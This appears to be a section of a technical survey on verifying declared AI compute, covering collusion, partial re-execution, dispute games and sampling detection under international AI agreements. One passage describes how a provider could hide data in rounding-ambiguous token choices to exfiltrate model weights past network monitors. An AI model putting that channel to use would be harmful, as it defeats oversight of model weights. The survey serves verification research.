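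Collusion is a problem for every system in this section because it removes the one honest participant each relies on. A provider that stands to gain $10 billion from a false result can easily bribe a challenger with more than any reward the rollup offers. The best defence is to let anyone challenge, despite the trouble that false identities cause, because the provider can't bribe people it doesn't know about.

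A client with a private job can't open it to everyone, but it can choose providers at random from a large pool and not tell them who else it hired. If 30% of the pool colludes, the chance of picking only colluders is 9% with two providers, 2.7% with three and 0.24% with five. Colluders would win a majority vote among five providers 16% of the time. Each extra provider has to do the whole job again, so for a large training run the client may not be able to afford more than two. The client also has to know who owns the companies in the pool, because one owner could register many of them.

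## Disputes between states over AI workloads

Two rival governments are much less likely to collude than two cloud companies, but they also won't show each other their models. That secrecy makes it hard to enforce an agreement to limit AI development, since each side would want to check what the other runs in its data centres. Researchers have proposed rerunning part of the work that a country says it did. The country that ran the work is the provider, and the country checking it is the challenger.

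### Rerunning a sample of declared work

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. In their *partial re-execution* method, the provider declares its code, its data and the states it saved during training. The challenger picks pairs of neighbouring saved states at random and reruns the training between them. To check a model in use, the challenger reruns a random sample of prompts.

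A match shows that the declared program leads to the declared result, which Baker and colleagues call *faithfulness*, but it doesn't show that the provider ran the program. For example, the training code could overwrite the weights with values hidden in the training data. Rerunning that code would give exactly the declared weights, although no training took place. The challenger therefore also needs *uniqueness*, meaning that nobody could feasibly produce a matching declaration without doing the declared work.

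Baker and colleagues list tests that make such forgeries harder. The provider may have to use starting weights and a data order that are both verifiably random. The challenger can look for sudden jumps in the weights and check for memorization of the most recent training data. It is unclear which combination of tests would be enough.

A provider could also join the records of two different training runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join is then false. If the run has 1,000 segments and the challenger reruns 30 of them, it has a 3% chance of finding the join. Bisection would find it every time, but the challenger would first have to rerun the training from the start, which takes as much computing power as the original run. It is more practical to check every segment with a test that takes little computation, such as the one for sudden jumps.

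Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a similar check in a mutually trusted data centre, which both sides believe won't leak what they bring into it. Ideally, it would report only whether the declaration is correct. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop, and they consider mutual trust in the data centre a demanding requirement. The provider has to bring in its code and weights, which they think a government might one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

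### When the results disagree

These proposals leave disagreements mostly to diplomacy, and none uses a refereed dispute game. Baker and colleagues suggest that the challenger first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, then demand more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases ask the provider to switch off its chips in the meantime. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sends disputes to an Executive Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The council can hold closed technical sessions, and if it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make a country give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

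*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes the closest thing to a dispute procedure. Devices on the data centre's network cables hash the traffic that enters and leaves, and the challenger receives only the hashes. The challenger later picks some hashes at random, and the provider must bring the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the provider, one by the challenger and one by a third party. Each cluster reruns the work separately, and no result leaves the room unless the clusters agree.

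If the provider's data are missing or don't match the hash, the provider fails the check outright. If the clusters disagree, the result stays in the room and an investigation begins, which Cankaya leaves for others to design. So when the challenger's cluster finds a violation, a cheating provider can keep that result in the room by having its own cluster report that everything is fine. The third cluster could break the tie, but that would be a majority vote.

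A dispute game could resolve this deadlock, although nobody seems to have designed one for this purpose. If the record is a 6,000-token exchange with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, rerunning it takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ additions and multiplications, and about 50 halvings would narrow the dispute to a single operation. As in Agatha, the clusters would first find the disputed operator and then expand only that operator.

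The clusters would also have to produce identical bits. This conflicts with building them from different chips, which Cankaya wants so that an attacker can't exploit the same flaw in all of them. They would need to use reproducible kernels or emulate the provider's chips from its configuration records.

### A referee that both sides trust

Making a chip that two rival governments both trust is very hard. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with very simple chips.

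The referee in a dispute game only has to check some hashes and do one multiplication and one addition. If the clusters reveal the numbers in that last step, the two governments don't need a shared chip. They and every other country in the agreement can each check the step on any computer they choose.

This partly answers Xia and colleagues' objection that, unlike with a cryptographic proof, a single party can't publicly verify the result of a refereed dispute. Other countries could confirm that the losing cluster got the disputed step wrong, but they would still have to trust that somebody had guarded the sealed room properly.

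Rollups also rely on a neutral blockchain and on deposits. Two governments can replace the blockchain's record-keeping fairly easily. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a splitter made of fused glass fibres that sends both countries the same stream of hashes. Both sides therefore hold the same list, and neither can change an entry without the other noticing. The provider recomputes each hash to check that it contains no hidden message to the challenger.

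Deposits are harder to replace, because a government that loses a dispute can reject the verdict and nobody can make it pay. The verdict would at most give the Executive Council better evidence than two contradictory statements. The penalty would be political, such as sanctions or the end of the agreement.

The bisection game doesn't work outside the sealed room, because the challenger needs the provider's weights and data to compute its own trace. A government would not publish its most advanced model so that rivals could check it.

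### Keeping the disputed step secret

How much data the provider must reveal in a dispute depends on where the search stops. If it stops at a multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the provider has to reveal both, about 134 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, and one of them may be part of the model's weights. Narrowing the dispute to one element of the result reduces this to 33 kilobytes, and narrowing it to one multiplication and addition reduces it to three numbers, or 12 bytes. A government might refuse to take part in a dispute without this extra narrowing.

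Until the last step, the clusters exchange only hashes, but ordinary hashes can reveal small pieces of data. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a graphics processor can hash all of them in seconds. A membership proof for one number includes the hash of its neighbour, so the challenger could work out that number too. To prevent this, the clusters must add a long random string to each number before hashing it. Both clusters must use the same strings, or their hashes would differ even where their numbers agree. The provider could supply the data together with a secret seed for generating the strings.

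The position of the disputed step also reveals information about the model, such as how many layers it has. A dishonest challenger could also start disputes just to see particular numbers, since a party that lies about its hashes can partly control where the search ends. Cankaya describes a smaller version of this problem, in which a cluster deliberately reports a fault to leak one bit, and suggests agreeing on a maximum rate of faults. A limit on lost disputes would work in the same way. It would also partly replace a deposit, because a country that had reached its limit could lose the right to start more disputes.

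The clusters could avoid opening any numbers by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The honest cluster would prove that it has numbers that match the agreed hashes and lead to its claimed result. Such proofs are slow to produce, but this one would cover only one step and perhaps a hundred hashes. An ordinary computer can check those directly in under a millisecond, so even a proof that took a million times as long would be ready within about a quarter of an hour.

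A proof of the last step protects only the data used in that step. The challenger's cluster still needs the provider's data for the search, so the sealed room is still necessary. The room must be extremely secure. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter when the room contains weights and customer data. Baker and colleagues would have the challenger supply and operate the chips while the provider controls everything that leaves the building. Without such a room, the provider would have to prove the entire sampled computation in zero knowledge. How much computation this takes depends on how large the sample has to be.

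### Countries that cheat only if they can hide it

A rollup has to stop every false result, because one could empty it. An agreement between countries may need less. Cankaya assumes that the provider is a *covert adversary*, a concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. More precisely, it stays honest if

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

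If a country would lose ten times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating, any detection probability above 10% is enough to deter it. This assumption fails if the country no longer cares about the agreement, or if it expects to gain so much from a violation, perhaps a decisive lead in AI, that no penalty matters.

Suppose a fraction p of the provider's records are false, and the challenger reruns k records chosen at random. Each one is correct with probability 1 − p, so all k are correct with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The challenger therefore finds at least one false record with probability

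1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 300 samples and 1% false records, this is about 95%. Smaller violations need more samples:

| Share of false records | 300 samples | 3,200 samples | 32,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 samples are as informative for a trillion records as for a million. The challenger has to choose the samples after the provider has committed to all its records, because otherwise the provider could make only those records correct. Choosing from a list of hashes also keeps the challenger from targeting the most interesting data.

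Cankaya estimates the work for 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. About three server processors could do the plain arithmetic in a day, but reproducing every rounding of the provider's chips would take at least ten times as much work. The provider doesn't need to store all the intermediate results, since a hash of one tensor near the end of the computation is enough to reveal a difference almost anywhere before it.

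Samples this small also make zero-knowledge proofs look affordable. At the speed and price Solberg reported for a model with 32 billion parameters, proving 3,200 such exchanges would take one graphics processor about five days and cost around $300. Longer exchanges and larger models would cost more, and the provider would have to use the whole-number version of its model. For models in use, proofs may still make the sealed room unnecessary before anyone builds one. Proofs of large training runs are much further away, so a sealed room is more likely to be useful for checking training.

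Sampling is unlikely to detect rare violations. If 1,000 records out of a billion are false, 3,200 samples have only a 0.3% chance of including one. This is a serious problem if the agreement bans particular uses, such as help with designing a weapon, because a violation might involve only a few conversations. It hardly matters if the agreement limits the total amount of training, since a large violation leaves many false records.

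Honest countries will also fail some checks. Baker and colleagues call hardware errors very rare, citing studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours. But Lei and colleagues found silent errors at ByteDance at a rate equivalent to about 500 per billion hours. Cankaya worries that an agreement would collapse if the challenger treated every such error as a violation, but also that cheating would be hard to deter if the provider could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction. A dispute game doesn't resolve this, because it can't show whether a mismatch was deliberate.

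### Work that nobody declared

The formula applies only to the records that the provider hands over. If a country correctly declares 90% of its work and leaves out the other 10%, all the declared records are true, and no amount of sampling will reveal the omission. The challenger therefore needs separate evidence that the records are complete.

Network devices supply part of this evidence. In Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues' design, the provider must be able to explain all the data that left the data centre, so it can't openly send out the weights of a secretly trained model. It could still hide information in a chatbot's answers by choosing between tokens that rounding makes equally plausible. The team estimates that the provider could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way and still pass a check that tolerates rounding differences. A data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000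 tokens per second, could then secretly send out 40 megabits per second, or a one-terabyte model in under three days. If the challenger can reproduce the answers bit for bit, the provider can't use this method. Tolerating rounding differences is therefore more dangerous in an agreement between countries than in a dispute over one customer's answer.

The devices also don't stop secret computing whose results stay inside. To detect it, the challenger can compare the total chip time the declared work needs with the time the chips were available. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations but takes 1.5 × 10²⁵, because the chips recompute some intermediate results to save memory. A challenger that accepts this explanation without checking it could miss a secret project half the size of the declared one.

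Electrical measurements may narrow that gap. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's supply current for 23.4 hours. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing prohibited training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. Incomplete or corrupt recordings of the permitted work can undermine this method, so someone has to check that the recordings are genuine. Similarly, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) assumes that the declared work really ran, and relies on reruns or proofs to confirm it.

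All these methods require the challenger to know where the chips are. A country could win every dispute over its declared data centres while training a forbidden model in one that inspectors don't know about. To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence services.
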